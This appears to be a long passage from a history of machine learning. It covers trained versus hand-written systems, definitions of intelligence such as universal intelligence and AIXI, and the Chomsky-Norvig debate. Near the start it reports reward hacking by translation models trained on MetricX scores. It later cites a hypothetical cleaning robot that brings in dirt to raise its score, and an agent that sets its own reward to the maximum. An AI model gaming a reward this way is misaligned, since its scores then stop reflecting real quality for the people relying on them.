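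Developers can also use a metric as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts all the parameters of a translation model instead of Och's fifteen or so weights. The metric then takes the place of a reward model, a network trained to predict which outputs people will prefer. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested CometKiwi, a fairly small translation metric from 2022, on the harder translation questions of a benchmark for reward models. CometKiwi did about as well as current reward models on German and better than all of them on Chinese.

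Good results on such a benchmark don't make a metric safe to optimise. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects bad translations that MetricX, another learned metric, fails to penalise, and finds that these failures lead to reward hacking when models train on MetricX scores. As with the shortened sentences of 2008, the models learn whatever raises the score, even when it makes the translations worse.

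## The leading systems of the 2000s: trained, programmed and mixed

By 2005 the leading systems for speech, parsing and translation were trained. The table compares them with leading systems for six other tasks and shows how much of each system people still wrote by hand.

| Task | Leading system | Learned | Written by hand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Hidden Markov recognisers, about 2004 | Probabilities of sounds and word sequences | Speech sounds, pronouncing dictionary | Roughly 15% of words wrong in phone conversations |
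| Parsing | Charniak and Johnson's parser, 2005 | Probabilities and weights | Kinds of feature | About 91% of phrases right |
| Translation | Google, 2005 | Phrase table, language model, weights | Kinds of feature | BLEU 0.513 from Arabic |
| Cheques | LeCun's reader, 1996 | Character recogniser | Rules for finding and cutting up the amount | 50% right, 1% wrong, 49% rejected |
| Faces | Viola and Jones's detector, 2001 | Choice and weights of 6,061 features | Shapes of the features | 92% of faces found, with 65 false alarms in 130 images |
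| Film ratings | BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, 2009 | Tastes of customers, traits of films | Forms of the models | Typical error of 0.857 stars |
| Chess | Deep Blue, 1997 | A few weights | About 8,000 features and most of their weights | Beat the world champion 3½–2½ |
| Web search | Google, 2008 | Little of the final formula | Formula combining 200 signals | Unpublished |
| Desert driving | Stanley, 2005 | Obstacle thresholds, road colour, speed | Path planning, steering | Won a 132-mile race |

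The first six systems were mainly trained, Deep Blue and Google's formula were mainly programmed, and Stanley was a mixture of both. These are famous cases rather than a random sample, so they cannot show what share of all AI systems were trained.

### A cheque reader in five steps

An automatic cheque reader saves a bank money if it reads at least half the cheques with less than 1% errors and leaves the rest to people. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, describe one of the first systems to reach this level. It works in five steps:

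- hand-written rules find the areas of the cheque that may contain the amount;
- other rules cut each area into pieces of ink, which may be whole characters or fragments;
- a neural network, LeNet-5, gives each piece and each group of neighbouring pieces a penalty for every possible character;
- a grammar removes readings that are not valid amounts;
- the program chooses the remaining reading with the lowest total penalty.

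Suppose the rules cut a badly written 4 in two. The network might give a total penalty of 0.7 to reading the pieces separately as "L" and "1", and 0.9 to reading them together as "4". The grammar excludes the "L", so the program reads a 4.

LeNet-5 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image. Its first layer therefore responds to a stroke in the same way wherever the stroke appears. This layer computes weighted sums over patches of 5 by 5 pixels, using six sets of weights, each with 25 weights and a constant. It applies each set at 28 × 28 positions, which makes 122,304 connections but only 156 parameters.

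The researchers trained it on 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on another 10,000. They also tried some simpler methods on digits that a human-designed formula had straightened.

| Method | Error rate | Error rate on straightened digits |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the image points | 12.0% | 8.4% |
| Copying the label of the most similar training images | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer of 300 units | 4.7% | 1.6% |
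| LeNet-5 | 0.95% | not reported |

Adding distorted copies of the training digits lowered LeNet-5's error rate to 0.8%. LeCun and his colleagues concluded that designers should rely more on learning and less on hand-designed features. But they compared only trained systems that worked directly on the images, so the table doesn't show how well hand-designed features would have done. In the same table, one hand-written formula removed at least half of some methods' errors.

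For the cheque reader, the team first trained LeNet-5 on 500,000 images of characters. They then trained a small part of the complete system on whole cheques, labelled only with the correct amount. Like IBM's maximum mutual information, the loss made the correct amount score better than its rivals. This last stage made little difference for cheques, but in a similar system for pen computers it reduced the share of misread words from 4.6% to 3.2%.

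Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, report that on a natural mixture of cheques their system read 50% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 49%. About one in fifty of the amounts it accepted was wrong. The company NCR built the system into its cheque-reading machines, and from June 1996 it read millions of cheques a month.

### Finding faces with 6,061 features

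A face detector has to check windows of many sizes across the whole image, and almost none of them contain a face. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) used features that compare the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. These features are quick to compute because a table of running totals gives the brightness of any rectangle from four numbers.

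More than 180,000 such features fit into a window of 24 by 24 points. AdaBoost, which combines simple classifiers by weighted votes, selected the useful ones using 4,916 labelled faces and images without faces. The first feature selected compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, which are usually lighter. The second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

The finished detector has 38 stages. A window that fails any stage is rejected at once, so the program computes only about ten of the 6,061 features for an average window. If each of ten stages keeps 99% of faces and 30% of other windows, together they keep 90% of the faces but only about six in a million of the other windows. Later stages can reject a false alarm but cannot recover a missed face. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones point out that learning methods usually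 aim for a low error rate rather than the extremely high detection rates this design needs. They therefore lowered the threshold of each stage after training.

Viola and Jones's detector found 92.0% of the 507 faces in 130 test images, with 65 false alarms. An earlier trained detector had found 94.4% with as many false alarms, but theirs was about 600 times faster. It processed 15 small images a second on an ordinary computer, which made face detection practical for cameras and other devices.

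### A tenth off the error at Netflix

Netflix judged entries for its prize by root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √[average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²]

If three predictions are wrong by 0.5, 0.5 and 2 stars, the average error is 1 star but the RMSE is 1.22, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Netflix's own program, Cinematch, had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the final test ratings. A 10% reduction meant reaching 0.8572, and the winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, reached 0.8567. A rival team had the same score to four decimal places but submitted its entry twenty minutes later.

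The training data consisted of about 100 million ratings by 480,189 customers of 17,770 films, so about 99% of the possible ratings were missing. One of the most successful methods, matrix factorisation, gives each customer and each film a short list of numbers. Suppose the average rating is 3.6, a customer rates 0.2 stars below average and a film gets 0.5 above. If the customer's tastes are (0.8, −0.3) and the film's traits are (1.0, 0.5), the predicted rating is

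3.6 − 0.2 + 0.5 + (0.8 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 4.55

Training sets all these numbers to minimise the squared error on the known ratings plus a penalty on large values, and nobody decides what the traits mean.

Netflix used two of the 107 methods that the leading team had combined after the first year, and adapted them to its full collection of more than 5 billion ratings. Together, the two methods had an RMSE of about 0.88, which was roughly three quarters of the improvement that eventually won the prize. To use the final entry, engineers would have had to build and maintain about a hundred more components. This would have reduced the error by only another 0.02 stars, which was too little to justify the work.

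According to *Datasets*, two researchers identified some of the customers in the shared data by matching their ratings with public reviews on another website. Lawsuits followed, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest.

### Deep Blue's rooks

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It used 480 custom chess chips and examined 100 to 200 million positions a second. Like Samuel's checkers program, it searched ahead and scored the positions where the search stopped. The score was essentially a sum of values for about 8,000 patterns that the chips could detect.

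For rooks, the chip checked five features of each file, or column of the board: whether an enemy pawn stood there (two possibilities), what blocked the way (four), whether one of its own pawns stood there (two), how many rooks had a clear path (three) and how close the file was to the centre (four). Each of the 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations had its own value. A special rule gave a rook about half credit for a file blocked by a pawn that might soon open it by capturing. The team considered this rule critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

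The team chose most features and values by hand but used automatic methods for two tasks. One program identified features whose exact values made little difference, and the engineers redesigned several of them. Another tuned the values for the pawns that shelter the king. Its results showed that the hand-set values were consistently too low, so the team raised them before the match.

Deep Blue also used data from 700,000 games between strong players. It gave moves a bonus according to how often, how recently and how successfully those players had chosen them. The engineers wrote the formula for this bonus themselves.

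A fast search reduced the need for a better evaluation. If a move loses a piece six moves later, a program that searches that far can detect the loss even if its evaluation does little more than count pieces. In backgammon, the dice create so many possible continuations that searching far ahead is difficult. Gerald Tesauro of IBM had already trained a neural network, TD-Gammon, to play backgammon close to the level of the best human players by the early 1990s. But strong search doesn't prove that hand-tuning was the best choice for chess. The Deep Blue team wrote that its tuning, both manual and automatic, was far from complete.

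### Why Google kept its formula

Web search seemed ideal for supervised learning. Google had records of users' clicks, and it paid people to rate results, so it had both data and a score. *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008) quotes the computer scientist Anand Rajaraman on a conversation with Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Norvig told him that Google ranked pages with a hand-made formula that combined 200 signals, such as the words on a page and the links to it. Google's best trained model was as good as the formula on the company's own measures of quality, and sometimes better.

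Norvig suggested two reasons for keeping the formula. One was hubris, since the experts who had written it believed they could do better than a trained model. The other was fear that a trained model might fail catastrophically on searches very unlike its training data. An average score is a poor measure of performance on rare cases, as the theory of expected risk also implies. But Norvig's account gives no evidence that the formula was safer on such searches.

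Edmond Lau, who had worked on search at Google, later gave another reason. He said Amit Singhal, who led the ranking team, disliked trained models because it was hard to find out why they ranked one page above another, and hard to correct a single fault. *The perils of tweaking Google by hand* (2007) describes one such fault. A search for "French Revolution" returned too many pages about the French presidential election, in which candidates had talked about revolutions in policy. Engineers gave more weight to pages containing the exact phrase, then had to check that the change did not make other searches worse.

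However, Google's engineers did not always understand why a change helped. Search Engine Roundtable's *The Google Search Algorithm Is A Lot Of Trial & Error Coding?* (2019) reports a former engineer's recollection that they sometimes tried things to see what worked, even when the change made no logical sense. The engineers were therefore also improving a score step by step, but by hand.

### Training a ranking at Microsoft

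Tuning by hand was easier when search programs used few signals. The Stanford course slides *Introduction to Information Retrieval* (2017) say that traditional systems used only a handful, such as how often a word appears in a document and how long the document is. Three weights with ten possible values each give 1,000 combinations to try, while 200 weights give 10²⁰⁰.

In 2005 Christopher Burges and his colleagues at Microsoft introduced RankNet, a neural network that gives each page a score s. They trained it on pairs of pages for which people had said which was better. If page A should rank above page B, the loss is

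ln(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

which is the logistic loss applied to the difference between the scores. Richardson, Prakash and Brill, in *Beyond PageRank*, used RankNet to rank pages by their general quality, before anyone had entered a search. It did significantly better than PageRank, Google's well-known measure based on links. But PageRank was only one of Google's signals, so this was not a victory over the whole formula.

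RankNet gives every pair of pages equal weight, but users mostly look at the top of the list. A common score therefore gives a relevant page at rank r a credit of 1/log₂(r + 1).

| Ranks of the relevant pages | Pairs in the wrong order | Total credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 12 | 10 | 1.27 |
| 3 and 8 | 8 | 0.82 |

The second ranking has fewer wrong pairs, but its first two results are useless. LambdaRank, which Microsoft introduced in 2006, multiplies the slope for each pair by how much swapping the two pages would change the total credit. Swapping a relevant page at rank 2 with an irrelevant one at rank 1 adds 0.37 to the credit, but the same swap between ranks 10 and 9 adds only 0.01. This weighting makes training concentrate on the top of the list, even though the credit itself, like an error count, gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

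Training did not always give better results. *Evaluating Learning-to-Rank Methods in the Web* compared trained rankings with a hand-tuned formula that used the same signals. The formula seemed to do about as well, but the comparison used too few searches to be sure.

### Stanley in the desert

In 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and none got further than eight miles. In October 2005 Stanley, a Volkswagen modified by Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford, completed a 132-mile course in just under seven hours and won $2 million.

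Lasers on Stanley's roof measured the height of the ground ahead. If two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold, the program treated them as an obstacle. But the car shook, so measurements taken a moment apart could make flat ground look like a step. The program allowed for more error the further apart in time the measurements were. To set the parameters of this test, the team had a person drive the car. They used the ground it drove over as examples of clear ground, and strips on either side as rough examples of obstacles.

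The lasers could not reach far enough for driving at high speed, so Stanley also used a camera. As it drove, the program learned the colours of the ground that the lasers had found to be clear, then looked for the same colours further ahead. Nobody had to label these images, and the program could adapt when the surface changed. Stanley used the camera only to set its speed, not to steer, which limited the harm a mistake could do. The team also fitted the rule for slowing down on rough ground to a human driver's behaviour.

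People wrote the programs that planned Stanley's path and steered the car. The team could write down the rules a good path has to satisfy, such as staying within the course and avoiding obstacles. Describing what a dirt road looks like in every kind of light would have been much harder.

### Data that nobody had to label

In 2009 Norvig and two colleagues at Google, Alon Halevy and Fernando Pereira, made a general case for relying on data rather than elaborate rules in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They argued that speech recognition and translation had succeeded because people already produce transcripts and translations for their own purposes, not because these tasks are easy. Parsing, by contrast, needs skilled annotators, who are slow and expensive and often disagree.

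Their first lesson was to use the large amounts of data already available rather than hope for annotated data. For instance, programs could learn how words are related from unlabelled search queries and their results. Another lesson was that memorising is a good policy when there is enough data. In 2006 Google had published counts of short word sequences from a trillion words of web text. With so many examples, a program can often look up how people use a phrase instead of working it out from rules, and a simple model can beat a more elaborate one trained on less data.

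The argument fits translation well but does not cover every success. LeCun's and Viola and Jones's systems depended on images that people had labelled for the purpose. The argument also does not explain why engineers still tuned Google's own ranking formula by hand, although they had more data than almost anyone.

### Where hand-work lasted

Trained systems were early leaders on tasks with many labelled examples and an agreed score. Postal services and banks needed to read digits, customers had rated films, and translators had produced millions of sentence pairs. In each case, engineers could measure whether a trained system was better and replace the old one if it was.

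Google's formula shows that data and a score were not always enough, because its engineers also cared about rare failures and about being able to trace a fault. How much such failures matter is partly a judgement. CSET's *Why Robustness Is Key to Deploying AI*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists web search among the best uses of machine learning, because new data arrive continuously and no single decision has high stakes.

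The systems also differed in how they could handle uncertain cases. A misread cheque can be expensive, but the cheque reader could pass doubtful cases to a person. Stanley had to drive without human help, and one missed rock could have ended its race.

Chess, web search and driving later moved towards training, though at different speeds. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to evaluate chess positions by playing against itself, and beat Stockfish, the leading program with a hand-written evaluation. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020, initially trained to predict the results of Stockfish's own searches, and removed the hand-written evaluation in 2023. Searching through possible moves remained important in both programs.

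Towards Data Science's *When to use a machine learned vs. score-based search ranker* says that Microsoft's Bing used trained ranking by 2009, and that Google still used a hand-made formula in 2011. Google added a trained component called RankBrain in 2015 and has added others since. But Search Engine World's *Google's Search Algorithm*, which covers documents from the US government's antitrust case, reports that Google's core ranking still relies on many hand-crafted signals.

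In driving, neural networks took over the recognition of roads, vehicles and people during the 2010s. Planning changed later. In 2024 Tesla released driver-assistance software to its customers in which a network trained on video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving.

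## 1995 to 2011: intelligence defined as success on a measure

The builders of expert systems thought that intelligence came from knowledge and reasoning with it. In the 1990s another view became more common, that a system is intelligent to the extent that it scores highly on some measure, however it does so. This view resembles the way engineers were training speech recognisers and parsers, but the two ideas are distinct and share only part of their history.

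### The rational agent

The best-known statement of this view is in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that became the standard introduction to the field. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the book's second chapter, call anything an agent if it perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Outside observers choose a performance measure, which defines success. An ideal rational agent then does "whatever action is expected to maximize its performance measure", given what it has perceived and any knowledge its designers built in. For each possible action a, the quantity to compare is

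expected value of a = sum over outcomes o of P(o given the evidence and a) × value(o)

This is the rule Chow proposed for reading machines in 1957, with value in place of loss and actions in place of readings.

One of the book's examples is an automated taxi. Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8 and 60 minutes with probability 0.2, while side streets always take 30. If the measure is average journey time, the taxi should take the motorway, which averages 28 minutes. If the passenger has to catch a train in 40 minutes and nothing else matters, it should take the side streets, because the passenger would miss the train one time in five on the motorway.

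A rational action can turn out badly. Russell and Norvig imagine a man crossing an empty street to greet a friend when a cargo door falls off a passing airliner and crushes him. Crossing was rational because he could not have foreseen the door falling.

Knowledge is still important in this account, but as a means to an end. The book's table of agents includes a medical diagnosis system whose listed goals are a healthy patient and low costs. Russell and Norvig also distinguish an agent's success from its autonomy, which is how far its own experience determines what it does. If a manufacturer knew that a clock's owner would fly to Australia on a certain day, it could build in a mechanism to change the time. The clock would then show the right time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the designer.

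An agent's behaviour depends on how its success is measured, and Russell and Norvig warn in a footnote that "you often get what you ask for". If a cleaning robot is scored on how much dirt it picks up, a clever one might bring in dirt every morning and clean it up again.

### Seventy definitions

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, then at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, wanted a definition of intelligence that would work for any machine. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists more than 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Some equate intelligence with knowledge or reasoning. The psychologist V. A. C. Henmon called it "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed" in 1921, and Lewis Terman called it the ability to think abstractly. Others refer to success. David Wechsler, who designed widely used IQ tests, wrote of the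 ability to act purposefully and deal effectively with the environment.

Legg and Hutter found three features common to definitions of intelligence: it belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it helps the agent succeed at some goal, and it includes adapting to different goals and environments. They combined these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

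They treated reasoning and learning as abilities that matter because they help an agent succeed. They considered Henmon's definition too weak, since a library contains a lot of knowledge but cannot use it.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence into a formula. At each turn, an agent sends an action to an environment, which returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the situation is. Legg and Hutter used rewards, as people do when training animals, because they could not assume that every agent understands instructions.

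The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = sum over environments μ of 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and this total is never more than 1. The sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer program can simulate, including ones with random events. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference machine, a simple computer that can run any program. Each extra bit in K(μ) halves the environment's weight in the sum.

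There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An IQ test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average if simple environments count for more.

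Two small environments show how the sum works. In both, the agent presses button A or B each turn, and a reward in turn k is worth 2^−k, so rewards halve with every turn. The steady environment gives a reward whenever the agent presses A. The alternating environment, which Legg and Hutter also use, gives one whenever the agent presses a different button from the turn before. Suppose the shortest program for the steady environment is 3 bits long and the shortest for the alternating environment is 5 bits long. Their weights are then 1/8 and 1/32. The last column of the table swaps the two lengths.

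| Agent | Reward in steady environment | Reward in alternating environment | Score with 3 and 5 bits | Score with 5 and 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses A | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Presses A, B, A, B … | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.083 |
| Presses A, repeats it if it pays, otherwise alternates | 1 | 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.094 |

The third agent has the highest score because it uses its first reward to find out which environment it is in. Legg and Hutter concluded for similar reasons that Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence. It plays chess superbly, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would score, since the human brain is also quite specialised.

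AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined in 2000, gets the highest possible score. AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience so far, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits that experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Legg and Hutter derived their formula from Hutter's work on AIXI, so its top score is unsurprising. No computer can run AIXI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that even if one could, nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start without any knowledge of roads.

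### Objections to the formula

Nobody can calculate K(μ) in general, because proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does, and some of those run for ever without anyone being able to prove it. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. One option is to test the agent on a random sample of programs and include running time in the measure of complexity.

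Legg and Hutter thought a definition could be good even if nobody can compute it, and they used randomness as an analogy. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, somebody could construct a sequence that follows a pattern and still passes them all. They argued that it is better to define the ideal and accept that every test of it is imperfect. This is a fair defence of the formula as a definition, but it doesn't give engineers a score they can optimise.

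The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. In the table, reversing the two program lengths changes the order of the first two agents. Legg and Hutter knew this could happen, but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can make almost any difference. Suppose that in one environment, pressing A in the first turn leads to no reward ever again, while pressing B leads to the maximum. On some reference machine, the program for this environment is so short that the environment gets 99.9% of the weight. The clever third agent then scores less than 0.001, while an agent that always presses B scores more than 0.999.

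AIXI itself can fail in a similar way. Suppose its reference machine gives great weight to an environment in which any departure from a certain routine ends all reward forever. As long as the routine yields a little reward, AIXI sticks to it and never discovers that its actual environment has no such penalty. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can therefore score close to the minimum when measured with a different reference machine, and that with some machines an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

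Pure prediction does not have this weakness. For a sequence that follows a computable rule, changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. A predictor can recover from bad assumptions because, as in supervised learning, it receives the right answer after every guess, whereas an agent receives only the results of the actions it takes.

The machines in these proofs are contrived. A rule that excluded unnatural machines might fix the measure, but Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found a satisfactory one. Until someone does, the formula defines many measures of intelligence, one for each machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the use of Occam's razor here, although it welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with performance in decisions.

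The formula also takes the reward as given. Legg and Hutter admit that the universe has no built-in reward for particular agents. They made the reward part of the environment because an agent that controlled its own reward could set it to the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. The formula ranks agents by how much reward they collect, whether or not the reward stands for something worth having.

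Other critics objected to judging an agent only by its behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes for a person by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter replied that they did not care how such a machine worked if it could succeed in a huge range of environments. They also left the amount of computation an agent needs out of their definition. François Chollet's later alternative measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

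### Optimisation power

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed measuring optimisation power by how small a target a process hits. It requires a ranking of all possible outcomes from best to worst:

optimisation power in bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

By Yudkowsky's measure, a training procedure that finds the single best of 1,024 possible spam filters has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. If three others are equally good, it has exerted 8 bits. The measure doesn't require rewards, but someone still has to choose the ranking and decide how to count outcomes. Yudkowsky also took intelligence to mean using few resources and working in many domains.

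In this example the 10 bits describe the training procedure's success. The finished filter sorts mail and does not search for better filters.

### Maximising value and being the result of maximisation

The claim that an intelligent agent maximises value is therefore easy to confuse with the claim that people produced a system by maximising a score. The first describes how a system acts and the second describes how it was made, so either can be true without the other.

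| System | Compares options by expected value when it runs | Parameters set by optimising a score |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's reading machine, 1957 | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The spam filter that counts exclamation marks | No | Yes |
| TD-Gammon | Yes | Yes |
| The square-root function of a calculator | No | No |

The finished spam filter only checks whether a weighted sum is greater than zero. It does not predict what will happen if it blocks a message or compare that with letting it through. TD-Gammon does compare its possible moves, by estimating the chance of winning from each resulting position.

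Some classifiers maximise a quantity when they run. Och's translation system, for example, chose the candidate translation with the highest weighted sum. It could not choose by BLEU, the score he tuned it for, because BLEU requires reference translations and the system had none for new sentences.

A classifier can still count as an agent under the textbook's definitions, as even a clock does. Russell and Norvig list a satellite image analyser whose action is to print a category and whose goal is to print the correct one. They can include it because the goal need not be represented inside the agent and "simply" describes how people will judge the agent. A classifier that always gives the answer with the highest expected score behaves exactly as a maximising agent would with the same two or three possible outputs. Nobody could tell from its answers alone whether it weighs the options or applies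 a fixed formula.

The difference shows when circumstances change. Russell and Norvig contrast a taxi that brakes whenever it sees brake lights with one that predicts the effects of its actions and chooses those that achieve its goal. If it starts to rain, the second taxi can update its estimate of how well its brakes work, and all its decisions change accordingly, while the first needs new rules. The spam filter is like the first taxi. If its owner starts to want advertisements, somebody has to retrain it with new labels.

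So a low loss is not evidence that a classifier has a goal, let alone that its goal is to lower the loss. Whether a system trained on a score pursues goals depends on the system, and cannot be determined from its training objective alone.

### Where the new definitions came from

The dates suggest that success at training systems on scores was not what led people to define intelligence as a high score. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already proved that anyone whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Russell and Norvig also use the term "utility function", and their definition of rationality applies equally to programmed and trained agents.

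Decision theory had also entered AI through planning. According to *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, Richard Bellman's 1957 work on sequences of decisions under uncertainty became the foundation of decision-theoretic planning in the 1990s, and reinforcement learning combines such planning with learning. Legg and Hutter took the concepts of agent, environment and reward from reinforcement learning, and a common response was that their work did little more than describe that field.

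Symbolic AI researchers had also linked intelligence to success. In 1976, Newell and Simon wrote of behaviour "appropriate to the ends of the system", and McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. They differed from Legg and Hutter mainly in their theory of what makes success possible.

Machine learning helped make a numerical definition of intelligence seem useful. Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) observe in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* that measuring a system's performance had come to mean computing its score on a public dataset, which let researchers compare methods and improve them step by step. Legg and Hutter wanted something similar for intelligence in general. Most likely, researchers working on trained classifiers and on rational agents both took the idea of expected value from decision theory, and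 the success of the classifiers later made the definition more popular.

### Breiman's two cultures

People who agree to judge a model by its success can still disagree about what counts as success. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures in his field, which Norvig summarises in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. Members of the data modelling culture assume that a fairly simple model, such as a straight line plus random noise, describes how nature works. They estimate the model's parameters from data and interpret them as facts about the world. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians worked this way. Members of the algorithmic modelling culture look for any function that predicts new cases well, even if its form has nothing to do with how nature works.

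Breiman belonged to the second culture. He argued that conclusions from a data model are about the model, and may be wrong about nature if the model fits badly. Several models may also fit almost equally well. For instance, the three spam filters that weighted the word "free" and red text differently all gave the same scores. A statistician who used one of them to report how strongly "free" indicates spam would have had no grounds for the figure.

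The example also supports the other culture. A test on similar mail cannot show which of the three filters will still work when spammers stop using red text. Someone who understood why spammers use each feature might know.

### Chomsky and Norvig

Noam Chomsky made a more radical criticism in 2011, at a symposium for the 150th anniversary of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Asked about statistical models of language, he said there had been some successes and many failures. He objected above all to a notion of success he considered new in the history of science: "It interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data."

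For Chomsky, science looks for the principles that explain what people observe. He had earlier compared mere observation to collecting butterflies. A trigram model may predict the next word well, but speakers start with something they want to express and do not choose words by looking up the previous two in a table. Chomsky had also shown in the 1950s that such models miss basic facts of grammar. An English verb must agree with its subject, as in "she never fiddles" and "I never fiddle", however many times the speaker repeats "ever" after "never". A model that uses only a fixed number of previous words has no information about the subject if the gap is long enough.

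One of Norvig's own examples shows what an explanation adds. When the justices of the US Supreme Court meet, each shakes hands with every other. A table can correctly list the number of handshakes for zero to nine justices, and the formula n × (n − 1) / 2 gives the same numbers. If Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45 handshakes, but the table would have no entry for ten.

Norvig agreed that engineering success is not the goal of science, but thought it was evidence that a model had got something right. He pointed out that all the major speech recognisers and the best entries in translation contests used trained statistical models. He said the same of search engines, which seems to conflict with his 2008 account of Google's hand-made ranking formula. Norvig had spent about 14 years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before he changed his mind.

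Norvig also argued that simple rules can give a false sense of understanding. English-speaking children learn the spelling rule "i before e except after c". In a trillion words of text, "i before e" alone was right 79% of the time, and adding the exception lowered this to 75%, because of words such as "science" and "society". English speakers also drop pronouns, as in "Looks good to me" and "Found it", although linguists had proposed that each language either allows this, as Spanish does, or forbids it, as English does. Norvig thought a theory that uses probabilities could describe such facts better than one that sorts sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical.

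Chomsky's claims about probability were the easiest to test. In 1957 he observed that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although neither sequence had ever occurred. In 2001 Fernando Pereira used a model trained on newspapers and found the first sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the second. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model, trained only on books from before 1955, and got a ratio of about 10,000. He accepted the argument about "never ever", but replied that it applies only to models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. Probabilistic grammars do not have this limit, because they assign probabilities to whole sentence structures.

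Norvig won the argument about whether probabilities are useful for describing language, but he did not show that an accurate model explains how people speak. He conceded that billions of parameters are hard to understand, though he thought people could learn from studying where a model succeeds and fails. Chomsky gave no reason to doubt that the models worked. A company that wants its dictation software to make fewer mistakes can use Norvig's standard and ignore how people produce sentences, but a linguist who wants to know why children learn some grammatical rules and never others needs to understand that process, which a lower error rate does not explain.

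## 2012 to 2026: from labelled tasks to predicting text and earning rewards

In 2012, the year after Chomsky's remarks at MIT, a neural network won an image recognition contest by such a wide margin that much of the field changed its methods. Since then, developers of leading AI systems have twice changed what training optimises. They moved from predicting labels for a single task to predicting ordinary text, and later added rewards for the system's own output.

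### AlexNet

The annual ImageNet contest gave every team about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. A system could name five categories for each test photograph, and its answer counted as an error only if the correct category was not among them.

| Entry | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Winner, 2010 | 28.2% |
| Winner, 2011 | 25.8% |
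| Runner-up, 2012 | 26.2% |
| AlexNet, winner in 2012 | 15.3% |
| Winner, 2015 | 3.6% |
| A person who had practised the task | 5.1% |

The runner-up in 2012 worked in two stages, like most vision systems of the time. Hand-written formulas first turned patches of the image into numbers. A common formula, SIFT, divides a patch into 16 cells and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions in each cell, which gives 128 numbers. A trained classifier then used these numbers to choose a category. Training could not change the formulas, so the classifier could not use anything they left out. Standard SIFT, for example, ignores colour.

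Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto replaced both stages with a single network. AlexNet was a convolutional network like LeNet-5, the digit reader of the 1990s, but had about 60 million parameters instead of 60,000. Its last layer gave each category c a score s(c), which the network converted into a probability:

p(c) = e^s(c) / sum over categories k of e^s(k)

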